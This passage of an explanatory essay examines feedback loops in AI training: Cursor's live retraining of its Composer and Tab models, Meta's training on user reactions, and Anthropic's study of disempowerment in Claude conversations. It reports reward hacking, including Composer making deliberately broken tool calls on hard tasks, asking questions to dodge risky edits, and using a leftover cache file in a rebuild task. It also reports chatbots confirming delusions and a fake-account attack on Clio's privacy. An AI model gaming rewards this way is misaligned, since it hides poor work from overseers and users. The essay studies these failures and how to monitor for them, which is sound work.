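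A single wistful message is unlikely to be that informative, but a chatbot's long memory of a user could be. If four independent clues were each three times as common among gameable users as among others, the combination of all four would be 81 times as common. The result is therefore most worrying for chatbots that remember a lot about their users.

The model's size is a weaker objection, because Williams and colleagues found similar harmful behaviour in three of Google's Gemma-2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, even though they had tuned the training less carefully for them. They expect better training methods to exploit ratings more effectively, although their own attempts to train over conversations of up to ten turns were unstable and did not increase harm significantly. But newer models may have safety training that is harder to undo, so the experiment does not show how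 they would behave.

In later work, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) tested models in conversations with real participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India about public policy, finance and health. It measured separately how often the models used manipulative tactics and whether participants changed their beliefs or behaviour. This distinction would help with the festival case, where the model's tactic is manipulative whether or not the user gives up on the tickets. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) focuses on measuring and detecting manipulation that targets vulnerable users. To replicate the original experiment directly on a newer model, researchers would have to train it on ratings and then test it with profiles of different users.

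## Cursor's coding agent, retrained on live use every few hours

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, retrains models on real customers' reactions as part of its normal business, whereas Williams and colleagues trained theirs on simulated users. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) explains how the company does this with Composer, an agent that edits a programmer's files and runs commands. It also describes two ways Composer learned to avoid bad rewards without doing better work.

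SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor in August 2026, according to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*. Bonifacic (2026), in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, reported on 30 November that the product had become Grok Build. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, which announced a model built with SpaceX's AI unit, describes training on trillions of tokens of Cursor data but does not mention retraining every few hours. It is unclear whether that retraining continues.

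### The five-hour cycle

Each cycle has five steps:

1. Cursor serves the current version of Composer and collects billions of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) from users' sessions.
2. It converts users' reactions into rewards.
3. It calculates how to adjust the model's parameters and updates them.
4. It tests the updated model for significant regressions. The tests include CursorBench, a set of tasks from its own engineers' coding sessions.
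5. If the results are good, it releases the new version.

Each retraining cycle takes about five hours, so a customer could use four or five versions of Composer, Cursor's coding agent, in a day. These customers may not notice the changes because they reach Composer through Auto, a setting in which Cursor picks the model.

Cursor does most of Composer's training in simulated coding sessions, but programmers are much harder to simulate than computers. Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* is an interview with Federico Cassano, research lead for Composer 2, and Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplies infrastructure for the training. Cassano said that models can sometimes detect a fake environment and then try tricks to earn a higher reward. Training on live sessions removes the difference between the training environment and real use.

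Live training is also less efficient than training in simulation. In a simulation, Cursor can run the same task 16 times. If 12 attempts succeed, training can compare them with the four failures, knowing that the task was equally hard each time. Cursor gets only one attempt at a real user's request, and if it fails, the cause may be the model or the difficulty of the task. Bad attempts also waste a real person's time, so Cursor uses live training only to improve a model that is already good.

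### How Tab learned when to suggest nothing

Cursor had already used live training on Tab, a smaller model that predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. The model receives 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it, and 0 if it shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

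$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The expected reward is positive only when p, the chance of acceptance, is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns 0.15 on average, while one with a 10% chance loses 0.15, so the model does better by withholding it. To set any other threshold t, a developer can reward acceptance with 1 − t and rejection with −t. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and also depends on the suggestion's size.

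The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted roughly as many suggestions as before, assuming the model had as many opportunities to make them. The main improvement was fewer unwanted suggestions. For example, if the old acceptance rate was 30%, users would have rejected 700 of every 1,000 suggestions before, and about 490 of the 790 that replaced them. But an accepted suggestion earns the same reward whether it is correct or a plausible mistake.

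### Why old data can mislead the next update

Both models learn by a policy gradient, a common method of reinforcement learning. Let s be the situation, such as the state of the user's code, a the model's action, R the reward, and π_θ(a | s) the probability that a model with parameters θ takes that action. The direction in which to change θ to raise the average reward J is

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\left[R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right]$$

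The average has to cover actions from the model that the developer is about to update. After an update, the existing logs contain the previous model's actions, so the developer has to release the new model and collect fresh data. For Tab, the release and data collection took 1.5 to 2 hours.

Suppose Composer asks a clarifying question in 5% of sessions, when 15% would be best. In the logs, questions received higher rewards than edits, so one update raises the rate to 15%. If Cursor trains on the same logs again, the update will still reward questions more and may push the rate to 25%. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues warn that old data increases the risk of overshooting like this. Users' reactions are noisy even in fresh data, so each update still needs a large batch of sessions.

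### What the A/B test measured

In an A/B test, live training improved Composer 1.5. Its edits persisted in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and latency, the delay before a response, fell by 10.3%.

Jackson and colleagues don't give the underlying rates, the number of users or the length of time an edit had to last. The test also didn't measure whether the code was correct, secure or easy to maintain. Some of the fall in dissatisfied messages may be due to the faster responses, because people who wait less may complain less.

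An agent can also improve its metrics by attempting fewer edits. Suppose an old version edits code in 900 of 1,000 requests, and users keep 720 of the edits, or 80%. A new version avoids the hardest requests and edits code in 800, and users keep 656 of the edits, or 82%. The persistence rate has risen by 2.5% in relative terms, and rejected edits have fallen from 180 to 144, but users have 64 fewer useful edits. Nothing suggests that this explains Cursor's results, but Composer did learn to avoid risky edits at one point.

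### Broken tool calls

Composer calls tools, for example to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded training examples in which a tool call was invalid. Composer learned to make an invalid call on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples carried no negative reward.

Suppose a success earns 1 and a failure −1. On a hard task with a 20% chance of success, a genuine attempt has an expected reward of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. Because of how the data was cleaned, a broken call has no effect on training, which amounts to a reward of 0. Every failed attempt makes genuine attempts less likely, and because the probabilities must add up to one, broken calls become more likely. This zero reward was unintended, unlike in Tab, where doing nothing was deliberately given a reward of 0.

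The table shows the effect on 700 easy tasks, with a 90% success rate, and 300 hard ones, assuming that a broken call ends the attempt.

| | Genuine attempts at every task | Broken calls on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 690 | 630 |
| Examples kept for training | 1,000 | 700 |
| Average reward in those examples | 0.38 | 0.80 |

The average reward more than doubles while the agent completes fewer tasks. Counting discarded examples would reveal the problem, since their number rises from 0 to 300. Cursor fixed this by including broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call gets a reward of −1, a genuine attempt with a reward of −0.6 becomes the better choice. The company has not explained how it discovered the problem.

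### Questions that avoided risky edits

Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, so it could not lose reward over code it hadn't written. It learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky.

Suppose an edit scores 1 if the user keeps it and −1 if the user rejects it, while a question scores 0. If the user has a 40% chance of keeping an edit, the edit's expected reward is −0.2, so asking a question has the higher expected reward. In this simple version, the agent would still edit whenever the user was more likely to keep the edit than reject it. Cursor's real reward had a quirk that kept the incentive to ask from ever reversing, though Jackson and colleagues don't specify what it was. Without intervention, the editing rate would have fallen steeply.

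Cursor caught this through monitoring and changed the reward until the editing rate stabilised, but it hasn't published the new formula. One possible fix is to penalise questions. With a penalty of 0.3 per question, editing has a higher expected reward than asking whenever the user has more than a 35% chance of keeping the result. With a penalty of 1, editing always has the higher expected reward, even when the agent has almost no idea what the user wants. As with Tab, the developer is choosing a threshold.

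A provider therefore has to test for both faults. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes one test for agents that edit code when they should only answer a question, and another for how agents handle ambiguous requests. An agent that asked the user about everything would score very well if only the first test were used.

### Do real users make cheating harder?

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that live training gives a model more to exploit, including the way Cursor collects and processes data, but argue that it also makes cheating harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users need working code and are less forgiving, so every attempted hack becomes a kind of bug report. They add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model.

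That last claim is true but doesn't help much, because reward hacking happens when the reward fails to capture what users want. The rest of the argument holds only if users notice a fault and react while Cursor is still collecting feedback, and if their reaction lowers the reward. Code that fails to compile usually meets these conditions. The programmer sees an error within minutes and undoes the edit or complains, unlike the simulated diners who couldn't see that their booking had failed.

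Cursor's own examples are less reassuring. The broken tool calls may well have annoyed users, but Cursor discarded those sessions, so the annoyance did not affect training. When Composer asked a question instead of editing, users had no code to reject. Cursor found that problem by monitoring the editing rate, and the reward did not correct it.

The argument is weakest for faults that appear late. Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but a security hole may go unnoticed for 90 days, or 432 five-hour training cycles. Suppose Composer can write a payment form with thorough input checks, which users keep 80% of the time, or a shorter form without them, which users keep 85% of the time. If a kept edit scores 1 and a rejected edit scores −1, the thorough version averages 0.60 and the short one 0.70, so training favours the short one. If one in ten of the short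 forms that users kept later caused a fault as bad as five rejected edits, counting those faults would lower the short version's average to about 0.28.

Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work on longer tasks, for which feedback will be rarer but clearer because users will judge a finished result. This feedback should expose faults that are visible when the task ends, but not the flaw in the payment form, which works until someone attacks it.

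Developers can also catch cheating in a simulation. While training Composer 2.5, Cursor deleted features from working software and had the model rebuild them. In one case, the model found a leftover cache file and used it to recover a deleted function's signature (the description of its inputs and outputs). Cursor discovered this using AI agents that monitored the training. Developers have an advantage in simulations because they set the task and know what they deleted, whereas in a live session they often don't know what a correct solution would look like.

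### Similar training in other products

Meta's chatbot is a counterexample to Cursor's argument, because real users responded favourably to a model that had become less helpful. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a second model to predict whether a user would give an answer a heart, called a Love reaction. They used this prediction as one of three rewards, along with helpfulness and safety, and tested three versions, each on at least a million prompts from real users.

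| Weight on Love reactions | Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart at the end of a conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The model with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who had typed gibberish.

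However, the goodbyes explain little of the 28% rise in hearts. About one reply in 1,000 originally received a heart, so the rise is about 280 extra hearts per million replies. The model added about 20,800 goodbyes per million replies. If each one doubled the chance of a heart from 0.1% to 0.2%, they produced about 21 of the extra hearts. Much of the rest probably came from a more cheerful tone, which Han and colleagues found was the most visible change. A monitor that counted goodbyes would detect the obvious hack but miss most of what raised the score.

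Meta trained its model on predictions based on users' past reactions. Training on live reactions, as Cursor does, would probably have reinforced the change rather than corrected it, because users' live reactions to the new version were more favourable.

Like Cursor, the *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), which describes a video recommender, argues that real feedback reduces reward hacking. In its A/B tests, training on users' reactions raised watch time by 0.610%, compared with 0.537% for training on a reward model. This is weak evidence of reduced hacking, because a recommender that exploited viewers' habits would also raise watch time.

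Others are adopting the approach for coding and other agents. *RL in Real Life*, an essay from the investor Greylock, names Cognition as another company that tuned code suggestions based on which ones users accepted. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes open-source software for building a similar loop from accept and reject signals.

### Monitoring a model that changes several times a day

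A five-hour cycle allows about 34 versions a week. If a programmer reports on Friday that the agent damaged a file on Monday, the provider needs logs that link the session to the exact model, system prompt and tools. The provider should also record which reward function trained that model. The EU AI Act's rules for systems that keep learning would not normally require any of this, because a coding agent is not usually high-risk.

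Cursor already does some of this in simulated training, where it tags saved samples with the model version and uses a fixed version of the surrounding software for each evaluation. Storing old models need not be expensive. Composer 2 has about a trillion parameters, but the changes from one simulated training step compress to a few gigabytes. Live updates may be larger. To investigate faults that appear late, the provider would also have to link each model version to the code that users kept. It could then check a random sample of edits three months later, if customers allowed it to see their code.

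The provider should track the reward and how often the agent behaves in certain ways, such as the share of requests that end in an edit, a question or a broken tool call. It should compare each new version's rates with those of a fixed earlier version as well as the previous one. If the editing rate starts at 80% and falls by 0.3 percentage points with each release, a rule that blocks falls of more than 1 point from the previous version would approve every release, yet the rate would be about 70% after a week. With 10,000 requests per version, the standard error of the difference between two versions is about 0.6 points, so a 0.3-point fall would be indistinguishable from noise.

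Some of these measures need limits that stop a release automatically. *AgentX* (2026) describes a recommender system in which AI agents write code changes and test them on live traffic. "Guardrail" metrics can block a change even if its main score improves. Han and colleagues similarly recommend using their Love prediction to approve releases only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factuality and safety. The prediction forecast hearts well, with a correlation of 0.95 across ten model versions, but it mainly captured positive tone.

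Frequent releases make false alarms a serious problem. If a provider checks 20 independent measures, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, about 18% of harmless releases will fail, or almost one a day. Staff may respond by loosening the limits. Repeating a failed check on new data before blocking the release would reduce false alarms to about one release in 500.

The tests can also become unreliable. Cursor found that it had accidentally trained Grok 4.5 on an earlier copy of its codebase, which gave the model an unfair advantage on CursorBench. Cursor left that benchmark out of the published results and removed the data from the training of future models.

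If a bad version gets through, the provider has to restore an earlier one. OpenAI needed about 24 hours to roll back GPT-4o, and Cursor could release four more versions in that time. If the fault developed gradually, the version just before the bad one may also be unsafe, so the provider needs the history of behaviour rates to decide how far back to go. It also has to stop training on rewards that the fault distorted, or the next update may bring the behaviour back. Rollback doesn't change code that customers have already accepted, but logs linking versions to edits would let the provider tell customers which files to check.

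## Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations

Cursor can observe whether programmers keep its agent's edits, but the provider of a general chatbot rarely sees what users do with its advice, because they act on it elsewhere. The provider has the conversations, but there are far too many for staff to read, and many are private. Anthropic built Clio to analyse conversations in bulk. In January 2026, its researchers published a study that used Clio to estimate how often the company's chatbot, Claude, risks distorting what people believe, value or do.

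### How Clio works

Clio uses language models to turn individual conversations into descriptions of large groups of them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, in *Clio*, describe five steps:

1. A model reads each conversation and extracts "facets", such as its language or the task the user wanted done. It describes the task in at most two sentences, without names.
2. Another model converts each description into a list of 768 numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers.
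3. An algorithm called k-means divides the descriptions into k clusters by placing k centres as close to them as it can.
4. A model reads 50 descriptions from a cluster and 50 from just outside it, then writes a title and summary for the cluster.
5. A model sorts the clusters into a hierarchy, which analysts explore on a map.

Clio might summarize Dana's question as "The user asked whether they were wrong to miss a relative's celebration" and put it in a cluster about family conflicts. An analyst would see the cluster's title, summary and size, but not her conversation. Nobody has to choose the topics beforehand, so Clio can reveal uses that the provider didn't expect. It is also cheap, at an estimated $49 per 100,000 conversations.

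To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial chats on known topics in 15 languages. Clio assigned 94% of them to the correct topic out of 20, compared with 5% for random guessing. Its accuracy was 84% on artificial chats about harmful subjects. Reviewers compared 200 real conversations with Clio's descriptions of them and judged 96% of the descriptions accurate. The main fault was that descriptions of long conversations sometimes left out some of the user's requests. This matters for feedback loops because they may develop over dozens of messages.

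### Privacy and the detail it costs

Clio protects privacy in four ways. The models leave private details out of both the conversation descriptions and the cluster summaries. Clio discards clusters with too few conversations or accounts. A model then audits the summaries and removes any cluster that still contains private information. In a test on 5,000 conversations, Tamkin and colleagues found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of the descriptions and none of the cluster summaries. They relied on a model for these judgements, though it had been right on 98% of 1,237 test examples.

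These results are encouraging, but they are not a guarantee. *Urania* (2025) describes Clio's protections as heuristic and asks whether a similar tool could offer differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect the output. Let D and D′ be two sets of conversations that differ only in one person's data. A randomised method M is ε-differentially private if, for every set of possible outputs S,

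$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]$$

With ε = 0.1, including Dana's chats could make any given result at most about 11% more likely. Tamkin and colleagues think such guarantees are hard to apply to Clio because it produces rich text.

A minimum cluster size doesn't provide this protection. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), which is about extracting private information from Clio's kind of output, uses a threshold of 50 chats as an example. In principle, an attacker with 49 fake accounts could write chats similar to a target's, so that the cluster containing the target's real chat reaches 50. Privacy would then depend entirely on the models that remove private details.

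Thresholds also hide rare events. With a minimum of 50, Clio would need about 300,000 conversations to show a pattern that occurs in 1 in 6,000. If the pattern were split evenly into ten variants, each in its own cluster, Clio would need about 3 million conversations to show them all.

For safety investigations, Anthropic drops the size thresholds and the final audit, and a few authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. Anthropic once used Clio to find a network of automated accounts generating search-engine spam, although no single conversation broke the rules. Staff can also read conversations flagged as violations, so there are exceptions to the promise that nobody reads users' conversations.

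### What counts as disempowerment

Clustering shows what people talk about, but researchers have to define a risk before they can count it. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain et al., 2026) calls someone "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Losing a skill does not count by itself, so a sailor who relies on GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars is not disempowered.

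A transcript rarely reveals what a person truly values, so the researchers mainly measured disempowerment potential, meaning the risk that a conversation distorts someone's beliefs, judgements or actions. Dana's quarrel could involve all three:

- Reality distortion: the chatbot tells her that her brother definitely resents her, which it can't know.
- Value judgement distortion: she asks the chatbot who was right, and adopts its verdict that he is toxic.
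- Action distortion: she asks what to do, and the chatbot writes a message cutting him off for her to send.

The researchers rated each kind as none, mild, moderate or severe. The table covers the moderate and severe levels, with rates from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| Kind of potential | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude validates questionable beliefs (1 in 245) | Claude confirms delusions or invents information (1 in 1,300) |
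| Value judgement distortion | The user regularly treats Claude as the judge of right and wrong (1 in 210) | The user systematically hands over moral judgement (1 in 2,100) |
| Action distortion | The user delegates some significant decisions (1 in 113) | The user delegates many decisions in different areas of life (1 in 6,000) |

Between 1 in 70 and 1 in 50 conversations were mild cases. If Dana asked only once whether she was wrong and got a blunt answer, her chat would probably count as mild. The scales for values and actions depend heavily on how much the user defers to Claude. Someone who keeps asking for verdicts can receive a mild rating even if Claude handles every request well, so the rates reflect users' behavior as well as Claude's.

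The rate of moderate or severe potential varied widely by topic. Sharma and colleagues found it in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in about 5% of conversations about health or society and culture. (The chart description in Anthropic's summary gives 9.5% for relationships.) The rate was below 1% for software development, which accounted for about 40% of conversations. An overall average therefore mostly reflects conversations in which this risk is rare.

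The researchers also measured four "amplifying factors": vulnerability, attachment to Claude, dependence on it, and treating it as an authority. About 1 in 300 conversations showed severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. Disempowerment potential was generally more common where these factors were stronger, but this correlation does not show that the factors cause it.

### How the researchers checked the classifiers

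The sample contained 1,499,397 consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed those with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. It passed 110,233 to a larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, which rated their severity.

To check Opus, a person labelled 50 English conversations on seven scales, one for each kind of distortion and each amplifying factor. Opus matched 74% of the 350 labels exactly and came within one level on 96%. Coming within one level is an easy standard to meet, because a classifier that always output "mild" would do so for every label except "severe".

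The researchers tested Haiku on 5,000 conversations that users had rated. It wrongly removed about 12% of those in which the full classifiers found moderate or severe disempowerment potential. Because this test judges Haiku only against the full classifiers, any kind of manipulation that both overlook will not appear as an error.

### Base rates and false alarms

When a problem is rare, as with emotional attachment to ChatGPT, even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 1 in 1,300 conversations contains severe reality distortion potential. A classifier detects 90% of these cases and wrongly flags 1% of the other conversations. The probability that a flag is correct is

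$$P(\text{true}\mid\text{flag})=\frac{0.9\times\frac{1}{1300}}{0.9\times\frac{1}{1300}+0.01\times\frac{1299}{1300}}\approx 0.065$$

In 1.3 million conversations, the classifier would flag 900 of the 1,000 true cases, along with 12,990 ordinary conversations, so about 6% of its flags would be right. A provider that counted flags would estimate the rate at 1 in 94, about 14 times the true rate.

A screening stage helps by removing most ordinary conversations before classification. If a screener passes 90% of true cases and 7% of the rest, true cases make up about 1 in 102 of the conversations that reach the classifier, instead of 1 in 1,300. The table shows how much this improves the result.

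| Method | True cases flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 900 | 12,990 | 6% |
| Screener first, with independent errors | 810 | 909 | 47% |
| Screener first, but the classifier wrongly flags 5% of the ordinary conversations it receives | 810 | 4,547 | 15% |

The last row is more realistic than the second because the ordinary conversations that pass the screener are likely to be the confusing ones. The screener also filters out 90 true cases that the classifier would have caught. Sharma and colleagues suggest that their own screener may have reduced false alarms, but they did not test this.

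The classifiers flagged only 0.076% of conversations as severe for reality distortion, so their false alarm rate must be far below 1%. But half of those flags would be wrong if the classifiers mislabelled just 0.038% of ordinary conversations. A check on 50 conversations cannot detect such a low rate. Even with random sampling, the researchers would need to check about 7,900 ordinary conversations and find no false alarms to be 95% confident that the rate was below 0.038%.

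A much easier check would be to have people read a few hundred flagged conversations and count how many were flagged correctly. Reviewers can't do this with ordinary chats because of privacy, but users who press thumbs-up or thumbs-down share the full conversation with Anthropic, so reviewers could check the flags on those conversations.

### Evidence that harm happened

The researchers also checked conversations with at least moderate disempowerment potential for signs of "actualised" disempowerment, in which the distortion seemed to have taken effect. For reality distortion, the signs included users adopting a false belief or acting on it. For actions, they included users regretting a message Claude had written.

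| Kind | Conversations with signs of actualised distortion | Approximate number in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 0.048% | 720 |
| Action distortion | 0.018% | 270 |
| Value judgement distortion | None detected | 0 |

In one group of about 50 cases, users had come to believe elaborate conspiracy theories. Some ended relationships or sent confrontational messages, and most continued to believe the theories. In another group of about 50, users had sent messages, often to partners or relatives, that Claude had drafted or coached them to write. Many regretted it immediately, saying things like "it wasn't me".

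Sharma and colleagues consider these rates a likely lower bound, because people may regret an action without returning to tell Claude, or never realise that anything went wrong. But false alarms would inflate the rates, and the checks here were much weaker. The researchers adjusted the classifiers' instructions until the results agreed with their own judgement on a handful of examples. They argue that a classifier prone to false alarms would have flagged many more conversations. The low count does limit the number of false alarms, but they could still make up a large share of the 270 cases.

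The transcripts also don't establish whether Claude caused a user's belief or regret. A user may have held a conspiracy theory for years before discussing it with Claude. Someone may regret a message because the recipient reacted badly, even if it expressed exactly what the sender felt at the time.

The evidence is better on how beliefs develop within a conversation. In most groups of conversations with reality distortion potential, the distortion escalated. Users asked for confirmation, Claude agreed emphatically, and users built on its answer. This is a conversation loop, and probably a user loop too if people leave with stronger beliefs. By contrast, most conversations involving value judgements or actions followed a stable pattern of users returning for one verdict or instruction after another, so monitoring only for escalation would miss them.

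### Approval first, regret later

Sharma and colleagues also analysed 563,612 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Of the ratings, 79.8% were thumbs-up. For all three kinds of distortion, the share was higher in conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. If a provider used such ratings as a reward signal, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, it could encourage more of this behaviour.

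Part of this difference could be due to timing. Thumbs-up ratings rose from 75.7% in the first month to 83.6% in the last, and flagged conversations also became more common. For example, if flagged and unflagged conversations both had 76% approval in the first half of the period and 83% in the second, and the flagged share tripled from 1% to 3%, flagged conversations would average about 81% approval, compared with 79.5% for all conversations. The researchers report that the pattern held in every topic, but they don't describe checking whether it held within each month.

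Conversations with signs of actualised distortion of value judgements or actions received ratings well below average. This suggests that people feel differently about advice after acting on it than when they receive it, so a provider that trains on their initial reactions would miss how they feel later.

However, the finding is partly circular, because the classifiers often used expressions of regret to identify these cases. Suppose 100 people send messages that Claude wrote, and 20 regret it, but only five return to say so. Those five will probably give poor ratings, but their ratings can't be used to judge how the other 95 felt. The result for value judgements is even weaker, because the researchers had no confirmed example to test that classifier on.

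Conversations with actualised reality distortion had above-average ratings, perhaps because people who have adopted a false belief are grateful to the chatbot that confirmed it. Giving more weight to long-term satisfaction, as OpenAI promised to do, might not help these users.

### What a preference model rewards

A common alternative to thumbs ratings is a preference model, which is a reward model trained on people's choices between answers. To test whether such a model would discourage disempowering answers, Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 artificial conversations designed to elicit them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated 32 answers to each, and the researchers kept the one scored highest by a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses.

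This "best-of-N" method shows what kind of answer a preference model favors as it chooses from more answers. Suppose half of the possible answers to a prompt are disempowering. If the model's scores are unrelated to disempowerment, it will choose a disempowering answer half the time, however many answers it compares. If it always scores disempowering answers below the others, it will choose one only when every answer is disempowering, which happens 1 time in 4 with two answers and 1 time in 16 with four.

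The standard preference model behaved much like the indifferent one. Having it choose from more answers did not reduce the share of disempowering responses or substantially raise it. The model did better than thumbs ratings, which appeared to favour disempowering conversations, but training on it alone would probably not solve the problem. This result is an average, and the effect could differ between prompts, as Shapira and colleagues found for sycophancy.

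Some of the researchers' examples are debatable. In one, a tired user with a deadline hasn't eaten by early afternoon and asks the chatbot to "just decide for me". One answer orders the user to eat and then work for 45 minutes, while another gives similar advice but leaves the decision to the user. The preference model scored the first 0.838 and the second −0.139. The researchers count the first as disempowering, but many people would find it more helpful. They also acknowledge that their grader sometimes treated identical advice differently because one answer added a phrase such as "you know best".

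### The rise from late 2024 to late 2025

Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, rising sharply around June 2025. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers could not check whether the same increase occurred across all use.

Users choose which conversations to rate, and the people who do so may have changed. As Claude improves, for example, fewer users may report basic failures, which would make other conversations a larger share of the total. As a rough estimate, if the number of thumbs-up stayed constant and the entire rise in approval from 75.7% to 83.6% came from fewer thumbs-down, the total number of ratings would fall by about 9%, and an unchanged number of flagged conversations would make up a share about 10% larger. A much bigger rise in that share would need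 another explanation.

Disempowerment potential increased within the high-risk topics too, so more conversations about personal subjects could explain only part of the rise in the average. Users may have become more willing to discuss their problems, or more vulnerable people may have started giving feedback. The timing roughly matches the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the rates rose gradually over several months. Worsening sycophancy is an unlikely explanation, because Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next.

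The researchers found that disempowerment potential in conversations about mental health tended to be higher in months when people rated more of those conversations, with a correlation of 0.92. This is weak evidence that users prefer conversations with disempowerment potential, because both figures rose during the year, and any two quantities that rise steadily over 14 months will be strongly correlated.

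### The limits of a company's own logs

The study examined each conversation separately, so it could miss dependence that builds up over weeks. If Dana asks Claude for a verdict in a new chat every day for a month, the researchers might count 30 mild cases and not notice that she has stopped deciding for herself. They also can't tell whether 1,000 flagged conversations came from 1,000 people or from 50 who use Claude constantly. Experiments that follow the same users can address this, as can interviews.

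Anthropic also chose the definitions, supplied the data and used one Claude model to judge conversations with others, so the judge may miss the same problems they do. But two of the four authors list affiliations outside the company, and the results are not especially flattering to it. The researchers presented *Who's in Charge?* at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning and published their classification instructions, so other providers could repeat the analysis on their own logs. Outsiders can't check the original results without the conversations.

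Anthropic has since studied a narrower topic, personal guidance, using a new sample. It collected 1 million conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered them by user to keep heavy users from dominating the results, which left about 639,000. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that 9% of guidance conversations included sycophancy, rising to 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality. These rates are higher than the disempowerment rates partly because sycophancy is a broader category and the study counted only conversations in which people asked for guidance.

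OpenAI's estimates of emotional reliance are the closest equivalent from another provider. OpenAI counted users and messages, while Anthropic counted conversations and found severe attachment in about 0.08% of them. Readers can't tell from these figures which chatbot has the bigger problem, since one attached user may have many conversations and send hundreds of messages.

Outside researchers usually have to rely on what people choose to share. Sharma and colleagues cite a study by Zhang and colleagues that identified six types of harmful behaviour in conversations with the companion chatbot Replika that users had posted on Reddit. Such posts can show that a type of harm exists, but not how common it is. Pataranutaporn and colleagues used posts from a Reddit community about AI partners, and found that several members had started using a chatbot for practical tasks and had unintentionally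 become attached to it. This kind of history is hard to reconstruct from single conversations.

Researchers can also use public collections of chats, such as WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, each with about a million conversations. Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on both and found uses markedly different from those on Anthropic's own service. WildChat contained many requests for image-generation prompts, and LMSYS-Chat-1M had more attempts to test the limits of models. Anyone can check an analysis of these collections, but the rate of disempowerment in them might be very different from the rate among people who ask a chatbot about their families.

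## Experiments on how AI use changes the user

Chat logs rarely show whether a chatbot changed someone's mind. To find out, researchers can measure people's judgement, randomly assign them to different systems, and measure it again. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a series of such experiments with 1,401 people. In the main one, the researchers trained a model on people's answers, had new people work with it, and measured the bias at each step.

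### From people to a model and back to people

Participants saw a set of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. The faces were blends of a sad and a happy photograph, so the researchers knew the correct answer. Half of the sets were more sad, so answering "more sad" over 50% of the time indicates a bias.

1. Fifty people judged 100 sets each and called 53.08% of them more sad. Most of this bias came from beginners, since the figure was 56.72% in the first block of trials and 51.87% after that.
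2. The researchers trained an image-recognition model on these 5,000 answers. It classified 65.33% of 300 new sets as more sad.
3. Fifty new people judged 150 sets alone and called 49.9% of them more sad. They then judged 300 more, and after each answer they saw the model's answer and could change their own. Their initial answers were "more sad" 50.72% of the time in the first block and 61.44% in the last, with an average of 56.3%.

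The figures in step 3 include only the answers people gave before they saw the model's answer to the same set, so their own judgement had shifted and they were not copying the model.

The model turned a bias of about 3 percentage points into one of about 15, and the new people picked up about 6 of those points, so one pass through this reinforcing loop doubled the original bias. But Glickman and Sharot did not train a second model on the third group's answers, so they did not test whether the bias would keep growing. A real provider would probably also train on answers from people who had never used the model, which would dilute the effect.

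To test whether people would pick up the bias from anyone, the researchers replaced the model with human partners. Fifty people studied the first group's answers and then called 54.8% of new sets more sad, which was not significantly different from the first group's rate. Another 50 people then worked with those answers. In two further versions, each with 50 people, the researchers misled participants about who their partner was.

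| Source of the partner's answers | What participants were told | "More sad" in the first block | "More sad" in the last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | An AI | 50.72% | 61.44% |
| Model | A person | 50.5% | 55.28% |
| People | An AI | 49.0% | 54.6% |
| People | A person | No significant change over time | Average of 51.45% over all blocks |

Both the answers and the label contributed, and the label had a particularly strong effect when people disagreed with their partner. In those cases, people changed their answer 32.72% of the time when they knew the partner was an AI, but 16.84% when they thought the same AI was a person.

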